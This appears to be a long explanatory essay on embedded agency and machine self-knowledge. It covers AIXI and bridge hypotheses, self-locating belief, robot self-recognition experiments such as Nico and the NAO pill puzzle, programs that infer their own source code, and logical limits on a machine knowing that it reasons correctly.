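Computable imitations of AIXI would also tend to leave themselves out of their models, for a different reason. Schmidhuber's agent has to encode its actions along with everything else, but AIXI's hypotheses are given the actions and only have to produce the inputs. A hypothesis that also explained the actions would be longer and would predict the inputs no better. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

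### Cai and the bridge hypothesis

An agent can appear in its own model and still be unable to make use of the fact. The example comes from *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post that Rob Bensinger wrote up from notes by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It features a toy agent called Cai, which receives a sequence of colours (cyan, magenta and yellow) and has to predict the next ones:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

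Cai starts by believing that it lives in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and fixed rules determine its next shade from its current shade and those of the tiles directly next to it. Cai believes it is the black tile in the middle. Only four tiles are directly next to it, so it supposes that each group of four colours represents those tiles in the order south, west, north, east.

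Even a perfect theory of the tiles would not let Cai predict a colour. The theory might imply that the northern tile is about to turn black, but it contains no cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai also needs a bridge hypothesis, such as that black tiles cause cyan inputs. There are six ways to pair three shades with three colours, and twenty-four orders in which Cai could receive inputs from the four neighbouring tiles, so even in this tiny world the same theory could be combined with 144 simple bridge hypotheses.

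Cai can also make its physics simpler by making its bridge more complicated. In the third group of colours, the northern place has cyan, where the other groups have yellow. The post gives two explanations:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Rules for the tiles | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless a third neighbour is white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

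Both fit all sixteen colours but predict different later ones. If Cai did not count a bridge's complexity against it, Cai could decide that the universe is a single apricot and give each of the apricot's atoms a separate link to some experience. If Cai insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its own inputs.

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger worries that designers might penalise complexity in the bridge too heavily or too lightly relative to complexity in the physics. He asks whether an agent that fully understood itself could do without bridges. He doubts it, because a learner needs one part that takes in new information and another that the information changes. Without a link between them, Cai would collect colours but learn nothing from them.

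A bridge can also connect an agent to its own hardware. If the agent can sense how much memory it is using, it can rule out any world that doesn't contain a machine with at least that much memory. With a microscope, it might see its transistors switching between two voltages, and would then only have to find out which voltage represents a 1.

### Foreseeing damage and death

Cai's model represents Cai as one black tile. But a tile with three possible shades is much too simple to do Cai's computing, so either the computing happens outside the grid or the grid has a finer structure that the model omits.

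This becomes a problem when Cai's own tile is about to turn white. Under Hypothesis A, any black tile between two white ones, including the middle tile, turns white unless a third neighbour is white. Cai could correctly predict this change and then go on predicting colours, because its bridge reads them off the four neighbours regardless of what is in the middle.

To predict that the colours will stop, Cai needs a longer bridge, such as "colours arrive only while the middle tile is black". Since that tile has been black all along, a bridge without the condition fits the past equally well, and a preference for short hypotheses favours it. As Bensinger notes, an agent can't revise its beliefs after dying, so it must form any correct belief about its death beforehand.

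The usual example for AIXI is an anvil dropped on the computer that runs it. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the probabilities in this theory may add up to less than one, because the interaction may end, and that the missing probability can represent this possibility. So the claim people sometimes make, that AIXI can't represent the end of its inputs, is slightly too strong. But a program that stops when the anvil lands needs extra bits to specify that, and no earlier experience supports them.

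Smaller accidents could teach a robot some caution. If a knock to the camera blacks out the picture and reduces its reward, a robot controlled by a computable approximation of AIXI can learn to protect the camera. It would not learn to protect its processor in the same way because, like AIXI, it would assume that all its later choices will be the best ones. It couldn't take into account that a knock to the processor might make it choose badly.

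### Predicting its own actions

An obvious repair is to make the hypotheses explain the actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter analyse an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and inputs as a single sequence, much as Schmidhuber's record does. In simplified form, the weight of a hypothesis changes like this:

AIXI: weight ∝ 2^(−length) × P(inputs, given the actions)

joint AIXI: weight ∝ 2^(−length) × P(actions and inputs together)

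The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A program that predicts the agent's own choices well now gains weight. As a side effect, the agent treats each of its actions as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

Researchers had usually assumed that this approach fails, without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter prove a failure in a very simple environment, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same bit back as its reward. AIXI's predictor learns this rule whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI's predictor does badly on at least one sequence of actions, where the probability it assigns to getting the right bit back every time shrinks towards zero. But no computer program could generate that sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose it. The proof therefore shows a weakness in the predictor but doesn't establish that the agent would behave badly.

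They also report a more encouraging result, which depends on rescaling the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol. These probabilities can add up to less than one. When they are rescaled to add up to exactly one, the joint predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, even if an adversary picks the actions. Whether anything similar holds when the environment involves chance is an open problem.

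Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keeps two separate sets of hypotheses. One is about the environment, and the other is about its own policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Its self-model ζ (zeta) averages over the policies it might be following:

ζ(next action) = sum over policies π of weight(π) × π(next action)

AIXI searches through every possible sequence of future actions, whereas Self-AIXI looks one step ahead. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy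 they will follow.

Catt and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but later work disputes those assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the policy Self-AIXI actually follows must be among those it considers. This is awkward because that policy depends on the self-model. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device also used for agents that predict each other, can meet this condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the original assumptions unjustified and proposes that the agent take a random action some small fraction of the time. With that change, it proves without ad hoc assumptions that the agent ends up close to optimal.

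Self-AIXI gives a clearer reason than Schmidhuber's for an agent to model itself, because the self-model replaces a long search. But the agent still doesn't represent itself as part of its world, because its prior treats its policy and its environment as independent. If it saw a neighbouring robot move erratically after its processor overheated, it would update its hypotheses about the environment, but not the weights of its policy hypotheses. It might learn from its own record that it acts erratically after hot spells, but it has no hypothesis in which a processor in the room produces its actions.

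The shortest description of a policy is often a goal. Suppose a robot moves three blocks around and always stops when A is on B and B is on C. We can predict its next moves better by assuming it is trying to build that tower than by using a long list of its past moves. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes software that forms such descriptions of itself by observing its own behaviour. The software starts with no notion of its goals, its abilities or the limits its surroundings impose. From a record of states and actions, it works out what each action requires and changes, what its behaviour seems to aim at, and which steps have to come first. In the tower, B has to be on C before A goes on B. The software can then explain a past action by what it contributed to the goal.

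The goal may be only a description. Botelho and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can describe a system in terms of goals and beliefs even if physical forces fully determine what it does. They distinguish an agent that merely describes itself this way from one that then adopts the goal and changes its behaviour to achieve it. They call their results preliminary. The software also gets a lot of help, since its sensors supply statements such as "A is on B" and label the agent's actions. The method could presumably find goals in another robot's record just as well, so the agent doesn't have to discover that the record is about itself.

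### Placing the agent inside the world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and world. It first lets the agent and the environment share storage, then has the environment do all of the agent's computing. In the most extreme version, the agent is a collection of bits in a larger computation, and damage to it is a change in those bits like any other.

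They use this framework to define a measure of intelligence for embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter grant that it seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they aren't convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The main gap for a newly created agent is that the measure assesses a program from outside and doesn't explain how the program would come to represent itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also describes a problem with self-modification. In one version based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment can reason itself into putting off an important task forever.

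In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to do without separate bridge hypotheses. One of their objections to AIXI is that it would take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel from its camera is black, as when a towel covers the lens. It would do so because "every pixel is black" is a short description of its inputs. In a description of the physical world, the same hypothesis would need a complicated exception for one camera.

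Their agent's hypotheses therefore describe the world from no particular point of view. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the agent knows its own source code and searches the described world for places where that code is running. If the code is running there on certain inputs, the agent should expect those inputs.

This requires a definition of what it means for a world to run a program. Kosoy and Appel's test is whether the world would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose the agent could respond to a red room by lifting either its left hand or its right. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if and only if it implies that the physical world would differ depending on which hand the agent lifts in response.

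Formally, a hypothesis is a joint belief about what every program outputs and what state the physical world is in. An operation called the bridge transform converts it into a belief about which facts about the programs show up in the physical world. For a single program with output 0 or 1, this gives

P(program is not running) ≤ 1 − d

Here d is the total variation distance between the physical predictions for the two outputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a lamp is on 90 per cent of the time when the output is 1 and 20 per cent of the time when it is 0, d is 0.7. The probability that the program is running is then at least 0.7.

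The test fails if the agent already knows the output. The agent can't compare a world in which 2 + 2 equals 4 with one in which it equals 5, so every world would count as running that sum. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace single probability distributions with sets of them, which allow the agent to leave a program's output entirely open. The agent judges each policy by its worst case in the set.

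An agent of this kind can represent its own death as a state in which the world continues but no longer runs its code. Unlike Cai, it doesn't have to add a special condition to a bridge. But the transform can establish only that a program is running, not that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal it running somewhere. An agent that judges by the worst case therefore couldn't act on a wish for some program not to run, so Kosoy and Appel require that the agent never prefer fewer running programs to more.

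Under this requirement, an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room must rank seeing neither as worst and seeing both as best. A selfish agent can't regard anything as worse than its own death, and no agent can want an end to a computation that amounts to someone suffering. When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, who can easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy replied that she didn't know. She later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She also told Filan that she and Appel had not yet proved any bounds on how much such an agent would lose while learning.

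The agent also has to know its source code from the start, which a programmer can arrange. It can then use the code to find which process in the world is doing its predicting. It could not learn this from the compressed log of the corridor, and a blank learner that had just discovered K would have no code to search for.

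## How could it work out which thing in the world it is?

Kosoy and Appel's agent locates itself in a description of the world by searching for its own source code. This wouldn't be enough for the robot standing in a row with four others of the same build. All five run the same program, so the search would find five matches. The robot might have a perfect map of the room, with every robot numbered, and still not know which number is its own.

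### What a complete description leaves out

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, but Perry never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

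John Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". If we replace the "I" with any name or description, the belief no longer explains why he stopped. Had he come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have checked his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. In a variation, mirrors at the ends of the aisle show him his own reflection, which he takes for another man. He points at it and says, truly, that "he" is making a mess, but he speeds up to catch the man instead of checking his own cart.

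Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". Later writers usually call them "self-locating beliefs". The author of a hiking guide might know the best way out of the wilderness from Gilmore Lake and still be lost, because he doesn't know that the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake. Two lost campers could believe every sentence in his guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

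To explain how such beliefs change action, Perry separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" each have a belief about a different person, but they are all in the same state, and each looks in his own cart. Similarly, five robots could contain the same instruction, "if my arm is stuck, stop the motor", and each would stop its own motor.

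Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so learning that a proposition is true narrows down which world one lives in. He borrows an example from Perry about Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. Lingens can use the books to rule out many worlds, but he can't learn from them alone who or where he is. For that he has to ascribe a property to himself, such as being in aisle five on floor six. Lewis argues that all belief works this way, since believing a proposition is ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it is true.

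If the robot has a complete description w of its world, five possibilities remain:

(w, robot 1), (w, robot 2), (w, robot 3), (w, robot 4), (w, robot 5)

More facts about w can't shorten this list. A self-locating belief can, because it removes pairs while leaving w as it is.

Lewis also imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of the world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are seeing it from.

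Lingens is better off because he does have a point of view. If the books convince him that Lingens is the only person looking at the shelves he sees, he can work out that he is Lingens. A language model that has read about many language models, itself included, starts out in much the same position as Lingens. The robot also has a record of the commands it has sent. Suppose each of the five robots tosses a coin every second to decide whether to lift its arm, and an overhead camera shows all five with their numbers. Our robot can cross off any robot whose movements differ from its own commands. After ten seconds, the chance that any of the other four still matches is about 0.4 per cent. But if all five use the same list of random numbers, they move in step, and our robot can't cross off any of them. Lewis's gods must be unable to run this test, because a god who decided to throw something and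 then saw which of them threw it would normally know which one he was.

Some philosophers deny that these cases involve a special problem, and compare Perry's mistake in the supermarket to not knowing that Cicero is Tully. *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* (Torre and Weber, 2019) answers that objective information alone can't resolve self-locating puzzles. A reader can learn from an encyclopedia that Cicero was Tully, but Lingens can read that Lingens is the man in aisle five and still not know that he is that man. The list of five robots supports this answer, since it stays the same length however much the robot learns about the room.

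Ruth Millikan raises a different objection in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), arguing that the relations an agent has to take into account when it acts are not, in general, the relations between words like "I" and the things they refer to. To pick up a cup, for example, a robot needs the distance and direction from its gripper to the cup, which the words "I" and "that" don't supply. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he intended. Whichever of them is right, an engineer still has to build a representation of the robot that controls the robot's own motors.

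### A field called "my name"

Tianxiao Shen's *From Machines To The First Person* shows how simple such a representation can be. It starts with a single computer that reports "I crashed" whenever a problem stops it from working. The computer doesn't need to refer to itself, and the "I" is just a character the programmer put in front of "crashed". Listeners can still tell which computer has crashed by where the message comes from, much as they can tell who is in pain by who is groaning.

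She then connects several computers and gives each a name, stored in a field called "my name". When a message begins "To a", every computer compares the letter with its own field and carries out the instructions only if the two match. For Shen, a computer's knowledge that it is a consists in having "a" in this field, which the program uses differently from the places where it stores other computers' names. Storing the sentence "a is a" would achieve nothing. The field also differs from ordinary data because the same content can be correct on one computer and wrong on another. If a technician copied a's entire disk onto a new computer, both would carry out instructions addressed to a.

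Suppose computer a loses the content of the field. It can still calculate and read and write files. It can also report "I crashed", because that routine never looks at the field. But it now ignores every message addressed to it. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, discusses a human counterpart, a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and is then injured and no longer knows who he is.

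Shen uses the same network to reconstruct Perry's supermarket. The computers share a file, and a computer that writes to it adds a check digit to make the number of 1s even, so an odd number reveals an error. A log records which computer wrote to the file and when. If a finds an error and the log lists a as the last writer, it compares that name with its own field and starts its recovery program, even if it doesn't remember the write. If the field is empty, a finds the same entry but can't connect it with itself. It then announces, "To a: you made an erroneous write", and asks a to correct the file, without knowing that it is addressing itself. It would ignore its own request under the network's rules, and the error would stay in the file.

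"I crashed" can't be wrong about which computer crashed. When b crashes, a looks b up in its list of names to find out whose work needs doing. If the list contains a mistake, a might take over c's work and leave b's unfinished. When a itself crashes, it doesn't look anything up, so it can't pick out the wrong computer. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Shen takes the idea from Wittgenstein, who pointed out that it makes no sense to say that someone has a toothache and then guess that it is oneself.

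The report can still be false. If someone wired b's fault detector to a's reporting routine, a would output "I crashed" when b crashed, even if a was running perfectly. The message would still be about a, but wrong about a's condition. So Shen slightly overstates the case when she writes that a can't mistake another computer's crash for its own. Whether it can depends on the wiring, and a blank learner with unlabelled inputs can't assume that a particular line reports on its own hardware.

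### From "there is a stone" to "I see a stone"

A robot could have the right name in its field and still not represent itself as seeing anything. Shen imagines a robot with a camera that can record that there is a stone in front of it. Adding a pressure sensor lets it distinguish seeing from feeling, but she argues that this isn't enough for it to represent itself as seeing. If the robot assumes that it sees a thing exactly when that thing is there, then "there is a stone" and "I see a stone" are equivalent for it.

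A robot that allows for mistakes can distinguish seeing a stone from there being one, and treat the first as evidence of the second. In Shen's example, a mining robot sees a stone, drives up to it, touches it and cuts off a piece to analyse. If the robot feels nothing, it concludes that it saw a stone where there was none, perhaps because a child had put a photograph in its way. If it feels something solid but the analysis shows another material, it concludes that something is there but not a stone. For instance, if nine out of ten things that look like stones are stones and the rest are photographs, the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that there is a stone. If its pressure sensor misses one stone in twenty and never responds to a photograph, then feeling nothing lowers the probability to about 0.31.

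Shen concludes that self-consciousness adds uncertainty about one's direct experience to consciousness of the world. This seems incomplete, because a computer in a control room could make the same calculation for cameras on five robots, even if none of the cameras were its own. It could conclude "camera 3 shows a stone", but to conclude "I see a stone", an agent also needs something like the "my name" field, or a way to find out which camera moves when it sends a command.

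She admits that her robot only follows a procedure that people wrote for it. It also can't doubt all its evidence at once, because its only concept of a stone is something that passes the three tests. She thinks an agent could draw such distinctions for itself only if it could learn.

### Nico and the mirror

In Shen's network, a person fills in the name. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, had a robot learn for itself which moving thing was its own arm. The robots that modelled their own bodies never faced this problem. Nico is a humanoid upper body with the proportions of a one-year-old child, and its program compares three hypotheses about each moving thing it sees:

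| Hypothesis | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Inanimate thing | Motion occurs at random, from sensor noise or because someone dropped the thing |
| Self | Motion is more or less likely depending on whether Nico's motors are running |
| Other animate thing | The same as for self, except that the program can't observe the motors and has to infer from the motion whether they are running |

The program starts with probabilities of 0.8 for an inanimate thing and 0.1 for each of the others. After each camera frame it updates them by Bayes' rule. For the self hypothesis, this means

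P(self | frames) ∝ 0.1 × product over frames of P(motion or stillness | state of Nico's motors)

At first the program gave motion a probability of 0.5 whether the motors were running or not, so it started with no link between the two. Nico then moved its arm to a random position about every five seconds for four minutes, with no mirror present and students sometimes walking past in the hall. By the end, the program estimated the probability of motion at 0.73 when the motors were running and 0.11 when they weren't. For inanimate things, its estimate was 0.02.

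Gold and Scassellati then froze these estimates and put Nico in front of a mirror. After one complete arm movement, the program classified the reflection as self, and its confidence stayed high. Next, Gold spent two minutes in view, sometimes nearly still and sometimes drinking water or juggling, and the program classified him as another animate thing. They repeated the whole procedure, including the learning, twenty times, and the program classified both correctly every time.

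The estimates explain why it was so quick. If Gold juggles while Nico's motors are off, each frame of motion has a probability of 0.11 under the self hypothesis, but up to 0.73 under the hypothesis that he is another animate thing. Nico's program processed about nine frames a second, so one second of juggling could favour the second hypothesis by millions to one. The reflection is harder to classify, since another agent could move in the same pattern. But only the self hypothesis predicts when each movement will start and stop, because it takes into account when the motors are running.

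Psychologists' mirror test requires more than this. In 1970 Gordon Gallup gave a chimpanzee ten days with a mirror and then, while it was unconscious, put red dye on its eyebrow and ear. When it woke, it used its reflection to reach for the marks. Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that Nico didn't learn what it looked like or reach for a mark. They argue that recognising oneself in a mirror doesn't require understanding other minds, and that the test may only measure how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. Scassellati called Nico's method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*.

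For this program, "self" means whatever moves when Nico's motors run. The arm and its reflection both qualify, and the program doesn't represent one as an image of the other. Nico's shadow would presumably qualify too, as might a person who copied Nico's movements closely enough. A robot can detect some imitators by their timing. The robot in *Self Detection In Robots* learned the usual delay between its commands and the movements it saw, a delay that a human mimic would find hard to match. But five identical robots moving in step would all have the same delay, and Nico's program would class all of them as self.

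### Which robot can still speak?

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, 2015) describes robots that reasoned their way to a fact about themselves in a puzzle devised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each take one of five pills. Three of the pills are harmless, and the other two make a robot unable to speak. A tester asks the robots which pill they received and accepts an answer only with a proof.

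The experimenters used three NAO robots, small commercial humanoids. They tapped each robot on the head instead of giving it a pill, and they had already muted two of them. When the tester asked the question, each robot tried to prove that it had not received a dumbing pill, failed, and tried to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound. It heard itself, tried the proof again and said, "Sorry, I know now!"

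Its reasoning, written out in English, goes as follows:

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robot that takes a dumbing pill can't speak afterwards | Programmed in |
| 2 | At time 2, I took either a dumbing pill or a harmless one, but not both | Programmed in |
| 3 | Time 4 comes after time 2 | Programmed in |
| 4 | At time 4, I said "I don't know" | Added after the robot spoke |
| 5 | If I had taken a dumbing pill at time 2, I would not have spoken at time 4 | Follows from lines 1 and 3 |
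| 6 | I did not take a dumbing pill | Follows from lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | I took a harmless pill | Follows from lines 2 and 6 |

The experimenters also programmed in the rule that leads to line 6: anyone who knows both q and that p rules out q also knows that p is false. The robot therefore had to derive only lines 5 and 6, plus line 7 to name its pill.

Line 4 is the only line that depends on what happened to this particular robot. In a simulated version of the test, the program gave the robot line 4 as soon as the robot spoke, because the theorem prover could not handle perception. A person then had to retype the question. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that a real robot would have to combine the sound with other evidence, such as the vibration of its own loudspeaker, and conclude that either it or something that sounded just like it had spoken.

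The physical robots are weak evidence that a robot can do this. The muted robots could presumably hear the voice too. If one of them had mistaken it for its own, it would have wrongly concluded that it could speak, but nobody would have noticed because it couldn't say so. A better test would record what the silent robots concluded. They could probably avoid this error by comparing the times of commands and sounds, much as Nico's program compares commands and movements.

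The robots' names raise another problem. The experimenters translated the tester's question into logic as a question about whether R3 had taken a dumbing pill, but line 4 is about "I". Bringsjord and colleagues cite Perry and designed their logic to distinguish "I" from a name, so the prover can't derive a belief about a name from a belief about "I" alone. Something therefore has to connect "I" with R3, and none of the premises they list does. In Shen's terms, somebody had already filled in the "my name" field.

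The same laboratory had earlier simulated a robot called Cogito that passes the mirror test by rubbing a red spot off its forehead. Its programmers gave it the rule that anything that twice performs the same action as Cogito at the same time is its reflection, whereas Nico had to learn the connection between its motors and what it saw. Cogito could also easily mistake another robot for its reflection, because a robot choosing at random between waving left and waving right would match both actions one time in four.

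News stories claimed that the NAO robots had shown some self-consciousness. A 2015 blog post from the REINS research project, *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?*, called this a gross exaggeration, since the robots only needed some well-known patterns of reasoning and a memory of what they had said. It argued that observing oneself is probably necessary for self-consciousness but is not sufficient. Bringsjord thinks no machine can be self-conscious, and he describes his work on the robots as engineering them to pass clearly defined tests.

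To find out which thing in the world it is, an agent seems to need only an inference about a labelled body. Lingens has his answer once he infers "I am in aisle five" from the shelves in front of him, whatever else may be true of his mind. The robot demonstrations don't go that far. Engineers listed the possible answers in advance for both Nico and the NAO robots, and also gave the NAO robots the link between "I" and a name. Nico did find a link of this kind, but its program didn't use the result. After classifying the reflection as self, Nico kept moving its arm at random, whereas Perry stopped and straightened the sack.

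A more demanding test would be to jam one arm in a row of five identical robots, show all of them the picture from the overhead camera, and check whether only the robot with the jammed arm stopped its motor. A robot could pass this test without knowing where its program was running. Nico's program would have picked out the same arm even if it had controlled Nico from a computer in the next room.

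## Can a machine learn its own program, and can it know that it reasons correctly?

A robot that has identified its own arm may still know nothing about the program that moves it. Engineers could give it the source code, as Kosoy and Appel's agent requires, but otherwise the robot has to infer the program from its own behaviour.

Suppose an agent knows that it runs one of three programs and considers them equally likely. One always prints 0, another prints 0 or 1 with equal chances, and another prints 1 nine times in ten. The agent sees that its first three outputs were 1, 1 and 0, and updates by Bayes' rule:

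| Program | Probability before | Probability of printing 1, 1, 0 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prints 0 or 1 evenly | 1/3 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.61 |
| Prints 1 nine times in ten | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.39 |

If the next ten outputs are five 1s and five 0s, the probability of the even program rises to about 99.6 per cent. The agent can learn this without looking inside itself, and an outsider who saw the same outputs would learn just as much. But the agent started with a list of only three programs, and it knew that the outputs were its own.

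### A program that guesses its own source code

A programmer can also build the answer in. Programmers call a program that prints its own complete text, without reading the text from a file, a quine. It might seem that a quine would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. It avoids this by using the same text twice, as an instruction and as the thing to print. An English version would be:

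Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this will write down exactly what they were given.

Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, wrote a program that has to discover its own source code. They call it a gauguine, after Paul Gauguin, who painted *Where do we come from? What are we? Where are we going?* The gauguine repeatedly guesses its source code. Its only evidence is its previous guesses, and nobody tells it whether any of them was right.

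The candidates come from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling programs by random choices. Each extra part takes another choice, so longer programs have lower priors. For each candidate, the gauguine works out how likely that candidate would have been to make the first guess with no history, the second guess after seeing the first, and so on. It multiplies these probabilities together and by the prior:

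weight(c) = prior(c) × product over i of P(c guesses hᵢ | h₁, …, hᵢ₋₁)

Here c is a candidate and hᵢ is the guess in place i on the list. The gauguine picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and adds it to the list as its new guess. To find out what a candidate would have guessed, the gauguine has to evaluate it, and the candidate may itself be a program that follows this whole procedure.

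The probabilities have to depend on the earlier guesses because the gauguine's behaviour does. To judge from old records how a doctor thinks, we have to compare each diagnosis with the test results she had that day, because a diagnosis that looks foolish given the final results may have been the best one available when she made it. Likewise, the gauguine's eighth guess might be sensible after seven others even if it would be strange with no evidence.

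A long program can become more probable than a short one if it predicts the guesses more exactly. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with playing cards. Someone sets aside all the cards that satisfy a secret rule, draws from them four times, putting the card back each time, and gets the king, queen, king and jack of clubs. "Face cards" is a shorter rule than "face cards that are clubs". But each draw has a probability of 1 in 12 under the shorter rule and 1 in 3 under the longer one, so the four draws together are 256 times as likely under the longer rule. The longer rule ends up with a probability of 0.37, against 0.14 for the shorter one.

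Chandra and colleagues ran the gauguine a hundred times, starting each time with an empty list. It typically considered several wrong theories about itself before it found the right one:

| Theory | What the program would be doing | What happened to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Wild guesser | Ignoring its earlier guesses and picking afresh from the grammar | Led at first, and lost ground after about five guesses |
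| Omniscient | Making the same guess every time, which happens to be correct | Usually failed by the second guess |
| Memoryless | Learning from its earlier guesses, but treating each one as if it had been made with no history | Stayed ahead of the truth for about seven guesses |
| Gauguine | Learning from each earlier guess in the light of the ones before it | Took over at about ten guesses |

The wild guesser leads because its program is very short, which makes it a reasonable guess when there is no evidence. But a program that ignored its history would keep scattering its guesses over the whole grammar, so a run of similar guesses is evidence against it. The omniscient theory fails as soon as two guesses differ. The memoryless theory involves the same mistake as judging the doctor's first diagnosis by the final test results. The theory is nearly right, and Chandra and colleagues call the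 error reasonable.

The gauguine almost always guessed its own source code within fifteen tries, and after that it did so reliably. Chandra and colleagues point out that it could have got stuck on a wrong theory, even though the method was sound.

### Where does the information come from?

Chandra and colleagues argue that a program can learn about itself from its own wrong guesses without circularity, even though nobody gives it feedback, because the interpreter, the software that runs the program, is outside it. Each run produces a new guess, and that guess is a fact about how the program behaves. This seems right. In the example with three programs, the outputs 1, 1 and 0 eliminated one of them although nobody had commented on the outputs. But behaviour can't distinguish two programs that would make every guess with the same probability. They fit any history equally well, so only their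 priors can separate them.

Another reason for doubt is that language models get worse when they train on their own output, and eventually produce gibberish. Researchers call this model collapse. Chandra and colleagues reply that the gauguine treats its guesses as things it produced and asks what kind of program would have produced them. A language model in training doesn't take into account that the text is its own. It also learns by imitation, which changes the very thing it would need to learn about. If an agent that printed 0 and 1 evenly trained itself to imitate the outputs 1, 1 and 0, it would start printing 1 about two-thirds of the time. The gauguine's program stays the same throughout. (Whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection is a separate question.)

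The grammar is a more serious worry, because Chandra and colleagues supplied it in advance. They reply that some grammar must always be built in, since the gauguine would need a grammar of grammars to learn this one, and another grammar to learn that. They add that the grammar covers a wide range of programs that make inferences about programs, and gives the gauguine itself only a minuscule prior. But the grammar still limits the candidates a great deal. Every candidate is a program that takes a list of guesses and makes an inference, so the gauguine never has to discover that it is this kind of program. A blank learner whose prior left out its true program could never find that program, however long it watched itself.

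The gauguine also assumes that the guesses on its list are its own. If someone gave it a list of another program's guesses, it would learn that program's code and output it as its own.

Emerson Pugh remarked that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. Chandra and colleagues answer that the gauguine doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because a short grammar covers a huge number of programs and the evidence narrows these to one. Quines show that even a complete description can fit inside the thing it describes.

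### What an ideal machine can know about itself

The gauguine can become confident about which program it is without knowing whether that program reasons correctly. A theorem prover seems better placed to find out, because it accepts only what it can prove. Logicians have studied idealised theorem provers with unlimited time and memory. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, treats a machine's knowledge as a list of sentences that a program keeps printing forever. The machine knows a sentence if that sentence eventually appears on the list. The list can include sentences such as "I know that 1 + 1 = 2", so the machine can know things about its own knowledge.

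By this definition, a machine that lists nothing is perfectly truthful, and a machine that lists every sentence is not. To exclude such cases, Alexander requires a "knowing machine" to satisfy five axioms:

- It knows every logical tautology.
- If it knows A, and knows that A implies B, then it knows B.
- It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers.
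- It knows that it satisfies the three axioms above.
- Everything it knows is true.

The last axiom is factivity. It requires the machine to be truthful, but not to know that it is. Alexander then considers two further kinds of self-knowledge, where K(A) means that the machine knows A:

Knowing that it is truthful: K(K(A) → A), for every sentence A

Knowing its code: K(K(A) ↔ program e lists A), for every sentence A and one particular program e

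William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no knowing machine can know both its own program and that it reasons correctly. The reason is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of axioms can't prove its own consistency if it includes Peano arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

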